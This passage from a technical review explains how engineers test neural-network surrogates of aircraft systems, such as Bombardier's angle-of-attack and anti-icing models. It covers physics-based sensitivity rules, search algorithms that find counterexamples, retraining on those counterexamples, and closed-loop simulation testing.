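For example, suppose the hot air at the wing root is at 140 °C, the total air temperature is −10 °C, and $h_{\text{out}}$ is twice $h_{\text{in}}$. The heat balance gives a skin temperature of (140 − 20)/3 = 40 °C. Raising the supply to 152 °C should warm the skin to 44 °C. If the network predicts 40 °C for the first flight and 36 °C for the second, its prediction falls by 4 °C when it should rise. This deviation exceeds a tolerance of 2 °C, so the network fails the test. An engineer can determine this by knowing only that the skin should get warmer, without knowing that the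 correct temperature is 44 °C.

| Expected change | First prediction | Second prediction | Deviation | Result with a 2 °C tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 40 °C | 36 °C | 4 °C | Fails by 2 °C |
| Rise | 40 °C | 39 °C | 1 °C | Passes |
| Rise | 40 °C | 60 °C | −20 °C | Passes |
| Fall | 40 °C | 43 °C | 3 °C | Fails by 1 °C |
| None | 40 °C | 43 °C | 3 °C | Fails by 1 °C |

The method includes an output tolerance because the rules come from theory but the network learned from noisy sensor data. An early version had no tolerance, and it consistently reported large numbers of violations in which the output had moved only slightly in the wrong direction. The method also allows inputs that aren't part of a rule to vary within the accuracy of their sensors. The output tolerance has to be wide enough to cover the effect of this variation, but a wider tolerance also hides more real errors.

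Neither system has a true physical invariant among its inputs, but Ben Braiek and colleagues still added one invariance rule for each network. Each rule checks that the network is smooth by requiring that changes within the input tolerances leave the prediction almost unchanged. The anti-icing network was sensitive to such changes, which they attribute partly to its few data points.

Two senior Bombardier engineers reviewed the approach. They already ask what-if questions about their models, such as what happens to a quantity if one input rises by 1%, and they saw the approach as a way to automate these checks on a large scale.

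### What a network can get wrong and still pass

A network that predicted 40 °C for every flight would pass every test above, because its deviation would always be zero and so never exceed the tolerance. A network that was 7 °C too warm everywhere would do as well as a perfect one, because the error cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other. An error of that size is realistic, since the original anti-icing network had an RMSE of about 4.1 °C at one sensor and 7.5 °C at the other on held-out flights. Engineers therefore need both the rules and a comparison with measurements, since each can miss errors that the other detects.

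The tests also don't measure the size of a change in the right direction. By the lift formula, flying 10% faster at the same weight should reduce $\alpha - \alpha_0$ by about 17%, but the rule would accept a drop of 1% or 60%.

Hydrologists have found both kinds of error. Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, compared neural networks with conventional models of river flow in selected US catchments where all the models fitted the measurements well. They raised rainfall by 10%, or temperature by 1 °C, and checked how the predicted flow changed. The networks fitted the measurements better than the conventional models, but their responses sometimes went against expectations, and even the direction of the response could depend on the training data. In other cases every model passed but they disagreed on the size of the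 response, so some of them must have been wrong about it. Testing only one model would not have revealed this.

The rules can also be wrong. Reichert and colleagues note that the expected response depends partly on expert judgement. In their example, the simple rule that more rain means more river flow can fail just after a short flood has peaked. A higher flood wave travels faster, so the flow at that point can be lower than it would have been with less rain. If all the models contradict the experts, the experts may have overlooked something.

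In the aircraft case, stall is the clearest danger. The angle-of-attack rules assume small angles, where increasing the angle increases lift. Past the stall, lift drops as the angle increases, and the reasoning behind the rules no longer holds. Ben Braiek and colleagues therefore describe their rules as local, to be applied near measured flights. Yet their search lets each input named in a rule move from its measured value to the end of its permitted range, which may be far from the measured flight. The Bombardier engineers warned that large changes, or changes to several inputs at once, can cause higher-order effects, which the separate influence of each input does not predict. They expected more sophisticated systems to need tighter limits on how far a test may move from the original flight.

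Rules cannot be written for some inputs. Slats and flaps change the airflow locally, so their effect on skin temperature depends on exactly where the sensor sits. Finding out whether they raise or lower the temperature would take a detailed flow simulation. Ben Braiek and colleagues left both inputs out of the anti-icing rules, so no directional test can show whether the network has learned their effect correctly.

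The two anti-icing rules for a working system also don't apply when some altered inputs push the skin temperature up and others push it down. If all six inputs change, they can rise or fall in 64 combinations, and the rules cover two of them. The rules often don't cover an ordinary climb, because rising altitude warms the skin while colder air and a higher true airspeed cool it. An engineer would have to know the sizes of these effects to predict whether the skin warms or cools overall.

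### When a relation is a fair test

A failed test is evidence against a model only if the relation applies. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, set four conditions for this. The relation must have a basis in physics or in the software. The change to the input must meet the relation's assumptions. The change must also preserve the problem's boundaries and the meaning of the outputs. The tolerance must be larger than the numerical error of the measurement used to judge the result.

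Li and colleagues tested networks that predict airflow-like fields around a cylinder by checking whether mirroring the whole scene also mirrored the predicted flow, as it should. One network had a median error of about 2% when predicting the next time step, but its median error on the mirror test was 74%. Part of that mismatch could have come from the test, because the cylinder in the data was 7.2 mm off centre and the computing grid was not symmetric. They therefore built symmetric grids without a cylinder. The networks failed all 18 tests on those grids, and in the first trial the mismatch was as large as the flow itself. These failures show that the networks do not reliably respect mirror symmetry, although the symmetric grids were also unlike anything in the training data.

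Other relations were unsuitable as tests. In a fluid of constant density, conservation of mass implies that as much fluid flows into any small region as flows out. On the coarse cylinder grid, even the reference simulation did not satisfy this relation exactly, so Li and colleagues could not set a meaningful absolute tolerance. They rejected the relation for an airfoil in compressible flow because air changes density at high speed. A test team that applied the relation without checking whether it held in these cases would have reported a fault in a model that was behaving correctly.

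Language models can now propose metamorphic relations, which may reduce the work of writing them. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) describes earlier work in which ChatGPT suggested relations, some of them novel, for nine software systems, but experts still had to check them. For aircraft systems, checking the relations is likely to remain the step that takes the most effort.

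### Building the physics in

Instead of only testing for physical behaviour, engineers can try to train it into a network. The simplest way is through the data. Ben Braiek and colleagues made artificial anti-icing points from cases where physics gives the answer:

- If the total air temperature and the supply temperature both shift by the same amount, up to 10 °C, the skin temperature shifts by that amount too.
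- With no supply pressure, the skin is at the total air temperature.
- At zero airspeed, the skin is at the supply temperature.
- With the system off, setting the supply temperature equal to the total air temperature gives a skin at that same temperature.

The heat balance satisfies all four exactly. Unlike the sensitivity rules, these four fix the size of the output as well as its direction, so they would make stricter tests. Training a network on all four would leave none to test it independently, so engineers would have to keep some out of training.

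Another way is to add a penalty to the training loss, the score that training tries to reduce. *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* (2026) does this for networks that track wear in power electronics. For an output that should never fall as input $x_i$ rises, the penalty has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max\!\left(0,\; -\frac{\partial f(x_n)}{\partial x_i}\right)^{2}$$

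The penalty is zero wherever the output rises with the input, and it grows with the steepness of any fall. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts compared with fitting the data. Training applies the penalty only at the points it uses, so the output may still fall between them. Ben Braiek and colleagues use a related penalty when they retrain their networks on inputs that failed a test.

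The training loss can include conservation laws in the same way. The usual reason, given in *AdaField* (2026), a paper on predicting surface pressure, is that models trained on data alone can violate basic aerodynamics. *CoFINN* (Doğan, Alemdar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on networks that predict the flow around an airfoil at Mach 0.7 as an image. The method treats each pixel as a small box of air, calculates how much mass, momentum and energy crosses its sides, and penalises any imbalance. The paper compared four types of network on ten airfoils at 31 angles of attack.

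| Network | Drag error, data only | Drag error, with conservation | Lift error, data only | Lift error, with conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 53.8% | 14.8% | 22.6% | 19.0% |
| Fourier neural operator | 31.7% | 13.6% | 19.0% | 22.5% |
| Vision transformer | 29.0% | 16.8% | 17.7% | 19.7% |
| Diffusion model | 52.6% | 77.7% | 49.0% | 57.4% |

These are the best results from several training set-ups. The figures with conservation are also the best of four penalty weights, chosen separately for drag and lift, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. But the convolutional network's drag error was below 20% at every weight, so the choice of weight does not explain the improvement. The lift results are much weaker. According to the paper's discussion, they improved across all training regimes, but the detailed results contradict this.

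The networks still failed to predict stall when they obeyed the conservation laws more closely. At 20 degrees, the simulated lift coefficient averaged 0.99, while the convolutional network predicted about 1.3 to 1.4 with or without the penalty. Doğan and colleagues think that errors in the drag direction dominate the penalty because they are much larger. A sensitivity rule that lift must rise with angle would pass the network's wrong answer here and fail the correct simulation. The penalty also cannot replace data, because training on it alone diverged every time and many flows satisfy the conservation laws, including a uniform stream with no wing in it.

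A third option is to build a property into the network's structure, so that it holds whatever the weights are. Sharpe and Hansman (2025), in *NeuralFoil*, do this for a fast surrogate of XFoil, a standard program for airfoil analysis. An airfoil turned upside down at the opposite angle of attack must produce equal and opposite lift. Their surrogate runs its network $g$ on both cases and combines the results:

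$$C_L(a, \alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,g(a, \alpha) - g(a', -\alpha)\,\big]$$

Here $C_L$ is the lift coefficient, $a$ the airfoil shape and $a'$ its flipped version. For a symmetric airfoil at zero angle, the two terms are identical and the lift is exactly zero. This matters for a vertical tail, where a small false side force would make a simulated aircraft turn.

Such a guarantee covers only the property itself. The surrogate's average drag error is 0.37% in simple cases and 2.0% on a harder test set, but these errors are relative to XFoil and don't include XFoil's own. Sharpe and Hansman also state that accuracy drops on inputs outside the training data despite the built-in physics. Testing for a built-in property also reveals nothing about what the network has learned. Li and colleagues designed their networks so that renumbering the grid points leaves the flow unchanged, and testing for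 this property detected none of the ten faults they had planted.

Rules about how a model's output should respond to its inputs can also be built into the model. *Physics-Constrained Neural ODEs for Learning Traffic Dynamics and Trajectories* (2026), on road traffic, notes that a network's output always rises with its inputs if all its weights are positive and the function applied at each unit is strictly increasing. Such a constraint holds even where data are missing or training is noisy. With an ordinary network, engineers would have to prove the property after training, as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) does near given points for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components.

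For the anti-icing network, a designer would reverse the sign of airspeed and angle of attack, since both cool the skin, and let the first-layer weights for slats and flaps take either sign. The designer would also have to replace the current units, which set negative sums to zero. With positive weights, these units can only produce curves that get steeper or stay straight, but skin temperature has to level off as supply pressure rises, because the skin cannot become hotter than the air that heats it. A smooth function that flattens at both ends, such as the hyperbolic tangent, would allow this.

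The drawback of a built-in rule is that data can no longer correct it. A network built so that lift always rises with angle of attack can never learn that lift falls after a stall, whereas one trained with a penalty for breaking that rule can still learn it if enough measurements show it.

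## How do search algorithms find inputs that break a model, and does retraining on them help?

Engineers can use a sensitivity rule to judge any pair of flights, but they still have to choose which pairs to test. They can vary the inputs of a single measured flight in countless combinations, and a network may break a rule in only a tiny share of them. Ben Braiek and colleagues therefore used search algorithms, which generate synthetic flights, score them, and use the scores to choose the next ones.

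Each synthetic flight is a fixed list of numbers, and the network makes its prediction in one quick calculation, so a search can try hundreds of thousands of flights. Simulated flights that unfold over time are harder to search because the order and timing of events also matter.

### Setting up a search

Suppose a measured flight has a calibrated airspeed of 180 knots and a weight of 30 tonnes, with slats out and flaps at 20 degrees. Under the rule for a rising angle of attack, the search can only lower the speed, raise the weight, and retract the slats and flaps, keeping speed and weight within their permitted limits. Ben Braiek and colleagues run a separate search for each measured flight and each rule that applies to it.

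The fitness function scores each candidate that satisfies the flight-envelope constraints by its deviation, or how far the prediction moves in the wrong direction. For example, if the network predicts 5.0° for the measured flight and 4.1° for a slower, heavier one, the fitness is 0.9°. If the tolerance is 0.5°, the candidate exceeds it and is a counterexample.

Scores below the tolerance are useful too, because a candidate that passes with a deviation of 0.4° may have worse ones nearby. Optimisation programs normally return only the highest-scoring candidate. Ben Braiek and colleagues wanted as many counterexamples as possible, so they changed the algorithms to save every valid candidate that exceeded the tolerance during the search.

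### Random sampling and the genetic algorithm

Random sampling draws each input at random from its range, discards invalid combinations and runs the network on the rest. It ignores earlier results, so an input that almost causes a failure does not lead to more tests of similar inputs. Researchers use it as a baseline because a guided search is worth the extra effort only if it performs better.

A genetic algorithm imitates breeding:

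1. Draw a random population of candidates and score them.
2. Choose parents by tournament, in which the fittest of a few randomly picked candidates wins.
3. Combine the values of two parents to make new candidates (crossover).
4. Change some values at random, so that the population stays varied (mutation).
5. Score the new candidates and repeat.

Ben Braiek and colleagues tried many settings and kept those that produced the largest number of unique, valid inputs. They used 30% of the candidates as parents and set the mutation probability at 25%. Their crossover cuts both parents' lists of values at the same point and joins the start of one to the end of the other. This can produce an invalid flight from two valid ones. In the example below, the assumed minimum speed is 130 knots with flaps at 20 degrees and 165 knots with slats and flaps retracted.

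| | Airspeed | Weight | Slats | Flaps | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 145 knots | 33 t | Out | 20° | Yes |
| Parent B | 175 knots | 36 t | In | 0° | Yes |
| Child | 145 knots | 36 t | In | 0° | No, too slow |

### One step of a particle swarm

Particle swarm optimisation imitates a flock of birds. Each candidate is a particle that moves through the range of possible inputs, and at each step its velocity and position change as follows:

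$$v' = w\,v + \varphi_p\,r_p\,(p - z) + \varphi_g\,r_g\,(g - z), \qquad z' = z + v'$$

Here $z$ is the particle's position, $v$ is its velocity, $p$ is the best position it has found so far, and $g$ is the best position any particle has found. The inertia weight $w$ sets how much of the old velocity remains, and $\varphi_p$ and $\varphi_g$ set the strength of the pull towards $p$ and $g$. The algorithm draws new random numbers $r_p$ and $r_g$ between 0 and 1 for each input at each step. These vary the strength of each pull so that particles keep exploring instead of travelling in straight lines (*Explicit pore pre-conditioning and inverse design of amorphous nanoporous carbon*, 2026).

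Ben Braiek and colleagues chose $w = 0.8$, $\varphi_p = 0.65$ and $\varphi_g = 0.75$. For the 180-knot flight, one particle might have these values. Slats and flaps stay at their measured values to keep the example short.

| | Airspeed (knots) | Weight (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Position $z$ | 170 | 33 |
| Velocity $v$ | −5 | 0.5 |
| Particle's best $p$ | 160 | 34 |
| Swarm's best $g$ | 145 | 37 |
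| Random numbers $r_p$, $r_g$ | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The new velocities are

$$v'_{\text{speed}} = 0.8(-5) + 0.65(0.4)(-10) + 0.75(0.6)(-25) = -17.85$$

$$v'_{\text{weight}} = 0.8(0.5) + 0.65(0.8)(1) + 0.75(0.4)(4) = 2.12$$

The particle moves to 152.15 knots and 35.12 tonnes, which is a valid flight. By the lift formula, $\alpha - \alpha_0$ should be about 64% larger than in the measured flight. If the network instead predicts a drop from 5.0° to 4.1°, the fitness is 0.9°. If the swarm's previous highest fitness was 0.6°, this position becomes the new $g$ and pulls every particle toward it in the next step.

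The search can handle invalid flights by never accepting one as a best position, so that both pulls lead towards valid flights. A particle can also move outside an input's range. *Microdroplet Generator Surrogate Enhancement and Inverse Design Through an Uncertainty-Guided Framework* (2026) moves such a particle to the nearest limit and reverses its velocity. It also notes that sharing $g$ makes a swarm converge quickly. Fast convergence saves time when there is one best answer, but in testing it can keep the search in one area.

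### The Bombardier comparison

Ben Braiek and colleagues gave all three methods the same number of inputs. The larger budget, about 903,000 inputs, is 250 for each flight and rule in the angle-of-attack training data. The counts below are averages over the ten data splits and exclude duplicates.

| Network | Method | Counterexamples from 361,000 inputs | From 903,000 inputs | Valid inputs | Duplicates among counterexamples |
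|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Random sampling | 1,302 | 3,186 | 31% | 0% |
| Angle of attack | Particle swarm | 9,340 | 25,134 | 44% | 32% |
| Angle of attack | Genetic algorithm | 920 | 2,161 | 28% | 10% |
| Anti-icing | Random sampling | 30 | 67 | 90% | 0% |
| Anti-icing | Particle swarm | 1,100 | 3,885 | 99% | 82% |
| Anti-icing | Genetic algorithm | 17 | 56 | 82% | 35% |

The swarm found about 8 times as many counterexamples as random sampling did in the angle-of-attack network and 58 times as many in the anti-icing network. Random sampling needed about 280 tries per counterexample for the first network and 13,400 for the second. This is consistent with *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Domain Knowledge* (Formica, Lawford and Menghi, 2025), which concludes from recent studies that guided search is more effective than random testing when failures are hard to find.

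The genetic algorithm did worse than random sampling on both networks. Ben Braiek and colleagues point out that ranking the three methods by share of valid inputs gives the same order as ranking them by performance. Crossover may be part of the reason, since it can combine valid flights into invalid ones, but they did not test this.

The ranking of the swarm and genetic algorithms is unlikely to hold for other problems. *Automated Discovery of Metainterfaces with Tailored Friction Laws* (2026) compared four search methods on equal budgets for designing surfaces with a chosen friction, and found the genetic algorithm the most robust. A test team with the resources should run more than one method.

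Recent work has also found that guided search does better than random choice, although mostly on models far from aircraft systems. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) tested models that reason about images. With the same starting inputs, validity checks and budgets, guided selection did better than random selection in all nine combinations of model and data set. In the three that the paper highlights, the failure rate under guided selection was 7 to 11 times as high. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) found significantly more failures with guided search in most, but not all, of 18 configurations.

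### Why the number of counterexamples measures neither coverage nor risk

Ben Braiek and colleagues treat two inputs as duplicates only if they are exactly equal. Flights at 152.15 and 152.16 knots therefore count as two counterexamples, although they almost certainly expose the same fault. The 25,134 counterexamples could come from hundreds of separate weaknesses or from a handful.

Ben Braiek and colleagues attribute the 82% duplicate rate for anti-icing to the swarm returning to its best earlier finds. However, the swarm is unlikely to repeat several continuous inputs exactly unless it has shrunk to a point or particles have stopped at the limits of their ranges. If they stopped at the limits, many of the repeated counterexamples lie as far from the measured flight as the search permits, where the sensitivity rules are least reliable.

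Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, directly measured how well search algorithms cover a system's failures. They tested an automated parking system, with each test described by three numbers, and a network that classifies handwritten digits. They ran each system on a regular grid of inputs, kept the inputs that failed, and measured how far each was from the nearest failure found by a search. A genetic algorithm and a swarm algorithm covered the failures no better than random sampling. Adding a reward for variety to the genetic algorithm narrowed its gap to random sampling by 52% on average, but did not put it ahead.

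Their explanation is that both algorithms looked for the best trade-offs between two scores. In a plot of those scores, failures fill an area, but the best trade-offs form only a line along its edge. Ben Braiek and colleagues use a single score, which would draw an ordinary swarm towards a single point. Saving every counterexample found along the way helps, but it doesn't spread the search evenly.

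Searches that try to vary their tests usually find fewer failures, so ranking searches by failure count tends to favor those that don't. In one comparison in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, the ordinary guided search found an average of 196 failures, while two versions designed for variety found 143 and 147.

*TESTNAV* (2026) searches for combinations of disturbances that offer the best trade-offs between harming a model's performance and keeping its input close to the original. On one task, it scored 0.704 for how quickly it found the best combinations, against 0.510 for random sampling and 0.557 for a greedy search that always moved to the best neighbour. Aircraft engineers could similarly score inputs on the size of the violation and closeness to measured flights, to find large violations where they trust their rules most.

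Random sampling, unlike guided search, can estimate how much of the search space is faulty, because its draws are independent. The estimate is the share of valid draws that fail, which is 1.1% for the angle-of-attack network (3,186 failures among about 284,000 valid draws) and about 0.008% for anti-icing. The same calculation for the swarm on the angle-of-attack network gives 6%, which is too high because the swarm concentrates on faulty areas.

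Even the random estimate does not measure risk. It gives every part of the search space equal weight, although real flights are common in some parts and very rare in others. It also counts exceeding the tolerance by 0.1 °C the same as exceeding it by 20 °C.

The direction of an error also matters. In the anti-icing network, rules that require the skin to get colder produced more counterexamples than rules that require it to get warmer. Ben Braiek and colleagues explain that the skin was warm in most measured flights, so the network had few cold examples to learn from. When the network breaks a cooling rule, it predicts that the skin will stay at the same temperature or warm up when it would actually cool, which is the dangerous error. Engineers could give such cases a higher score. Formica and colleagues describe a tool called ATHENA that combines a fitness function generated from the requirement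 with one written by engineers who know which conditions are likely to cause trouble.

### Searching with gradients

The swarm and the genetic algorithm need only the network's predictions. If engineers also have its weights, they can use calculus to find how the fitness would change with a small change in each input. This list of slopes is the gradient, and a gradient-based search repeatedly takes a step uphill:

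$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \Pi\big(\hat{x} + \eta\,\nabla\,\text{fitness}(\hat{x})\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to a nearby valid input. If fitness rises by 0.02 °C for each degree of supply temperature and falls by 0.01 °C for each knot of airspeed, the next candidate has hotter supply air and a lower airspeed.

Gradients help most when a model has a very large number of inputs. In *Staying on the Attractor*, Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) searched for weaknesses in networks that predict turbulent flow on a grid of 128 × 128 × 128 points, with over six million velocity values. From each starting flow, they took thirty gradient steps to increase a score for the kind of failure they were looking for, such as a prediction that stops changing or one that amplifies small disturbances. Between steps, they corrected the flow so that fluid neither appeared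 nor disappeared, and kept the total disturbance at 5% of the size of the flow.

A gradient search tends to climb the nearest peak and miss higher ones, and it has no gradient to follow for an input with only two settings, such as a slat that is either in or out. The gradient can also be misleading. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, compared gradient search with differential evolution, a population search that makes new candidates from the differences between existing ones. They tested four types of network that predict pressure and velocity in a heat exchanger from 102 inputs. Differential evolution outperformed gradient search on the types with unreliable gradients, and random changes of equal size almost never succeeded.

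All four types had similar test errors, from 1.3% to 1.5%. But when the search could change three inputs, it pushed the error above 30% in 94.5% of cases for one type and in 13.1% for another. The changed values stayed within physical limits, but most of the 102 inputs describe a smooth heating profile along a wall, and a spike at one point resembles a faulty or hacked sensor more than an operating condition. That suited Roy and colleagues, who were studying such attacks, but a search for foreseeable conditions would need another constraint to keep the profile smooth.

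### Bayesian search for slow models

Bayesian search suits models that are expensive to run. It fits a cheap statistical model to the scores found so far, and uses this to predict the score $\mu$ of an untested candidate and the uncertainty $\sigma$ of that prediction. It then tests the candidate with the highest value of

$$a = \mu + \kappa\,\sigma$$

With $\kappa = 1$, a candidate with a predicted deviation of 1.5 °C and an uncertainty of 0.5 °C gets a value of 2.0. Another with a predicted deviation of 0.5 °C and an uncertainty of 2.0 °C gets 2.5, so the search tests the second candidate first. With a larger $\kappa$, the search favours unexplored areas more.

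Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, used this rule on six image classifiers, with 10,000 changes to each starting image. They counted a failure whenever a changed image received a different label from the original. Random sampling found one twentieth as many failures as the Bayesian choice. This ratio is identical for all six classifiers, to the last printed digit, which is very unlikely in separate experiments on such different networks, so the size of the advantage needs independent confirmation.

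The extra calculation is worthwhile only if it saves slow runs. *Automated Discovery of Metainterfaces with Tailored Friction Laws* found no meaningful benefit from Bayesian search because its model was already quick to run. The anti-icing network is also quick to run, so a high-fidelity simulation that takes hours for each flight is a much better candidate. Ben Braiek and colleagues did not try Bayesian or gradient-based search, so we don't know how either would have compared with the swarm on their two networks.

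### Retraining on the counterexamples

Once a search has found where a network breaks the rules, engineers can retrain it on those inputs. Normally they would add each input to the training data with its correct output, but for a synthetic flight they know only the direction in which the output should change. Ben Braiek and colleagues therefore add a penalty $R$ to the training loss:

$$R = \begin{cases} \big(\max(\text{tol},\,\text{dev}) - \text{tol}\big)^2 & \text{for a directional rule} \\ \max(\text{tol}^2,\,\text{dev}^2) - \text{tol}^2 & \text{for an invariance rule} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda R$$

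The penalty is zero when the deviation is within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 °C, a 4 °C deviation from a directional rule gives a penalty of 4, and a 3 °C deviation gives a penalty of 1. Under an invariance rule with the same tolerance, a 3 °C deviation gives a penalty of 5.

The weight $\lambda$ balances the penalty against the fit to measured flights. A trained network already fits those flights well but has many violations, so retraining with a badly chosen weight would reduce the violations but worsen the fit. Ben Braiek and colleagues recalculate $\lambda$ for each batch of training data as a power of ten, which keeps the weighted penalty $\lambda R$ between a tenth of the network's original data loss and the whole of it while any violation remains. Their published pseudocode multiplies $\lambda$ by the data loss instead of the penalty. This must be a misprint, because the counterexamples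 would then have no effect on training.

Each network was retrained separately on the counterexamples from each search method. The table shows RMSE on held-out measured flights, with two figures for anti-icing, one for each skin sensor.

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Violations before | Violations after | Reduction | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | Random sampling | 5,267 | 1,012 | 81% | 0.498° | 0.497° |
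| Angle of attack | Particle swarm | 39,551 | 5,747 | 85% | 0.498° | 0.996° |
| Angle of attack | Genetic algorithm | 2,850 | 636 | 78% | 0.498° | 0.444° |
| Anti-icing | Random sampling | 509 | 0 | 100% | 4.09 and 7.52 °C | 4.73 and 7.92 °C |
| Anti-icing | Particle swarm | 20,545 | 18 | 99.9% | 4.09 and 7.52 °C | 4.42 and 6.83 °C |
| Anti-icing | Genetic algorithm | 459 | 4 | 99% | 4.09 and 7.52 °C | 3.98 and 7.16 °C |

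Retraining reduced violations by 78% to 100%, but its effect on accuracy varied widely. Retraining on the swarm's counterexamples doubled the angle-of-attack network's error, while retraining on the genetic algorithm's reduced it by 11%. The genetic algorithm had found the fewest counterexamples, but it was the only method whose retrained networks were more accurate on every output.

Ben Braiek and colleagues think that a high density of counterexamples can harm accuracy, and they also point to differences in the counterexamples' quality. In the angle-of-attack training data, the swarm supplied about 21 counterexamples for each measured flight, and the genetic algorithm about 2. Density alone cannot explain the results, because random sampling supplied only about 3 and left the error unchanged. The paper reports average errors without their spread, so the smaller differences in error could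 be due to chance.

### When a larger error may be acceptable

The Bombardier engineers would accept some loss of accuracy, arguing that a model with an average error of 1° that follows the physics across the flight envelope can be more useful in several applications than one with an error of 0.5° that often breaks the rules. The smaller error applies only to conditions like those of the test flights. Engineers want the model mainly for conditions nobody has flown, where that accuracy is little help if the model responds in the wrong direction.

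This is a good argument when engineers use a model to compare designs or ask what happens if an input changes. It is much weaker when they compare a prediction with a fixed limit, such as whether the wing skin stays above freezing. An error of several degrees then matters even if the network follows every directional rule. At the engineers' suggestion, Ben Braiek and colleagues added a setting that multiplies $\lambda$, so users can choose the balance for each application.

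The choice between consistency and accuracy may also result partly from not knowing the correct outputs. Dai and colleagues had a detailed simulation that could supply them. They selected a few hundred disturbed flows, some from gradient searches and the rest from the network's predictions and from disturbances of the simulated flow. They ran the simulation from each one to compute what would happen next, then retrained the network on the results.

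The network predicts turbulence step by step from its own previous output, and retraining raised the median time before a prediction failed from 21 steps to 721. The retrained network also had the best short-term accuracy of the methods compared. Retraining with the same amount of new simulation data from ordinary flows reached only 47 steps, so most of the gain came from the choice of flows. Retraining on the full set also fixed a fault in which the predictions stopped changing after a while, but the fault returned when Dai and colleagues added flows from later in the network's own predictions to that set.

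### Did the violations disappear, or only the known ones?

Ben Braiek and colleagues tested the retrained networks on counterexamples found earlier around held-out flights and counted how many still failed. The networks had not trained on these, so the improvement does extend beyond the training examples. But a reduction of 100% only means that none of the 509 known counterexamples still failed. The team did not search the retrained networks again, and retraining changes the whole network, so it may have created weaknesses where the old network had none.

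Some of the known counterexamples would probably have passed after any retraining. The search selected them because one particular network got them wrong, and another network trained on the same flights would make somewhat different errors. To measure the penalty's contribution, Ben Braiek and colleagues would have needed to retrain a network without the penalty and test it on the same inputs. Dai and colleagues included such a control, and ordinary retraining raised the time to failure only from 21 steps to 38.

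The percentages are also a poor way to compare search methods. Each retrained network was tested only on counterexamples from the method that had supplied its training examples, so it is unknown how the network retrained with the genetic algorithm would have done on the swarm's. It is also unclear how the "before" counts were calculated. They are larger than the counts per data split that the paper reports for held-out flights, such as 39,551 against 2,828 for the swarm on the angle-of-attack network. Adding up the swarm's counts for all ten splits, including duplicates, gives about 41,000, which is close to 39,551, but the same sum for random sampling gives 3,403, while the reported "before" count is 5,267.

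### Keeping some tests independent

Once engineers have trained a network on a counterexample, passing that test is no longer independent evidence, because training adjusted the weights until the network passed and may not have improved its predictions on other inputs. The same applies to a rule if training penalised the network for breaking it.

Test data can also lose its independence without being used for training. Suppose engineers test 20 retrained networks on the same nine held-out flights and keep the best. If all 20 are equally good and their errors are independent, the chosen network's measured error will typically be about 40% below its true error, purely by chance. Networks trained on the same flights make similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but the measured error would still tend to be too low.

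*Benchmarking Convolutional Neural Network and Graph Neural Network based Surrogate Models* (2025) compares networks that predict the drag of cars. The researchers used the usual safeguard of withholding the test cars during training and evaluating the networks on them once, independently. Duan and colleagues also had separate test data for measuring accuracy on ordinary images, and their classifiers improved on it after training on 1,000 failures. But they did not report searching again for failures in the retrained classifiers.

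For the Bombardier networks, engineers would have to divide the measured flights into three groups before starting any search. They could search around the first group for counterexamples to use in retraining, and use the second to choose between versions of the network. They would leave the third group unused until the network was final, then measure the network's error on those flights and run a new search around them, preferably with a different algorithm. If the results led them to retrain again, they would need new flights for the next final test.

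This is feasible for angle of attack, which has 1,338 flights. Anti-icing has 90, so each group would have about 30, leaving very little to train on. Engineers could instead use counterexamples to decide which conditions to fly next. A new measurement under those conditions would show whether the network or the rule was wrong, and it could serve either as training data with a known answer or as an independent test.

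## How are failures found in simulated flights that unfold over time?

The anti-icing network takes one steady flight condition and returns one number. A collision avoidance system has to give good advice every second, and each piece of advice changes where the aircraft will be when the system gives the next. Engineers test such a component in a closed loop. The component reads the aircraft's simulated state, its output changes the flight path, wind or another pilot disturbs the result, and the component reads the new state. Formica and colleagues say that tests must cover this interaction between the software and its surroundings, which makes the tests slower and more expensive.

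A failure in a closed-loop simulation may require several events in a particular order, so the number of possible tests grows very quickly with the length of the encounter. If one of ten things can happen in each second of a 50-second encounter, there are $10^{50}$ possible encounters.

*Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sartaj, Muqeet and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of closed-loop test. In a software-in-the-loop test, the real avionics software flies a simulated aircraft. A hardware-in-the-loop test also uses the real avionics hardware, and a pilot-in-the-loop test takes place in a real environment. Testers traditionally write each scenario by hand and watch the result, which can take days for a limited set of scenarios. Sartaj and colleagues used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) to fly a simulated drone so that it broke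 written constraints. This revealed four types of fault in an industrial ground-station display. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) still describes simulation testing of small drones as mostly manual, and proposes using several language-model agents to write the tests and analyse the flight logs.

### Turning a requirement into a number

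A search over whole flights needs a score for each flight. Engineers can get one by writing the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its two main operators are $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}$, which means "at every moment from $a$ to $b$ seconds", and $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}$, which means "at some moment from $a$ to $b$ seconds".

Each STL requirement has a robustness $\rho$, which is positive if the flight meets the requirement and negative if it breaks it. The size of $\rho$ is the margin. For an altitude $h$ that must stay at or above a limit $c$, or reach it at least once, the robustness is

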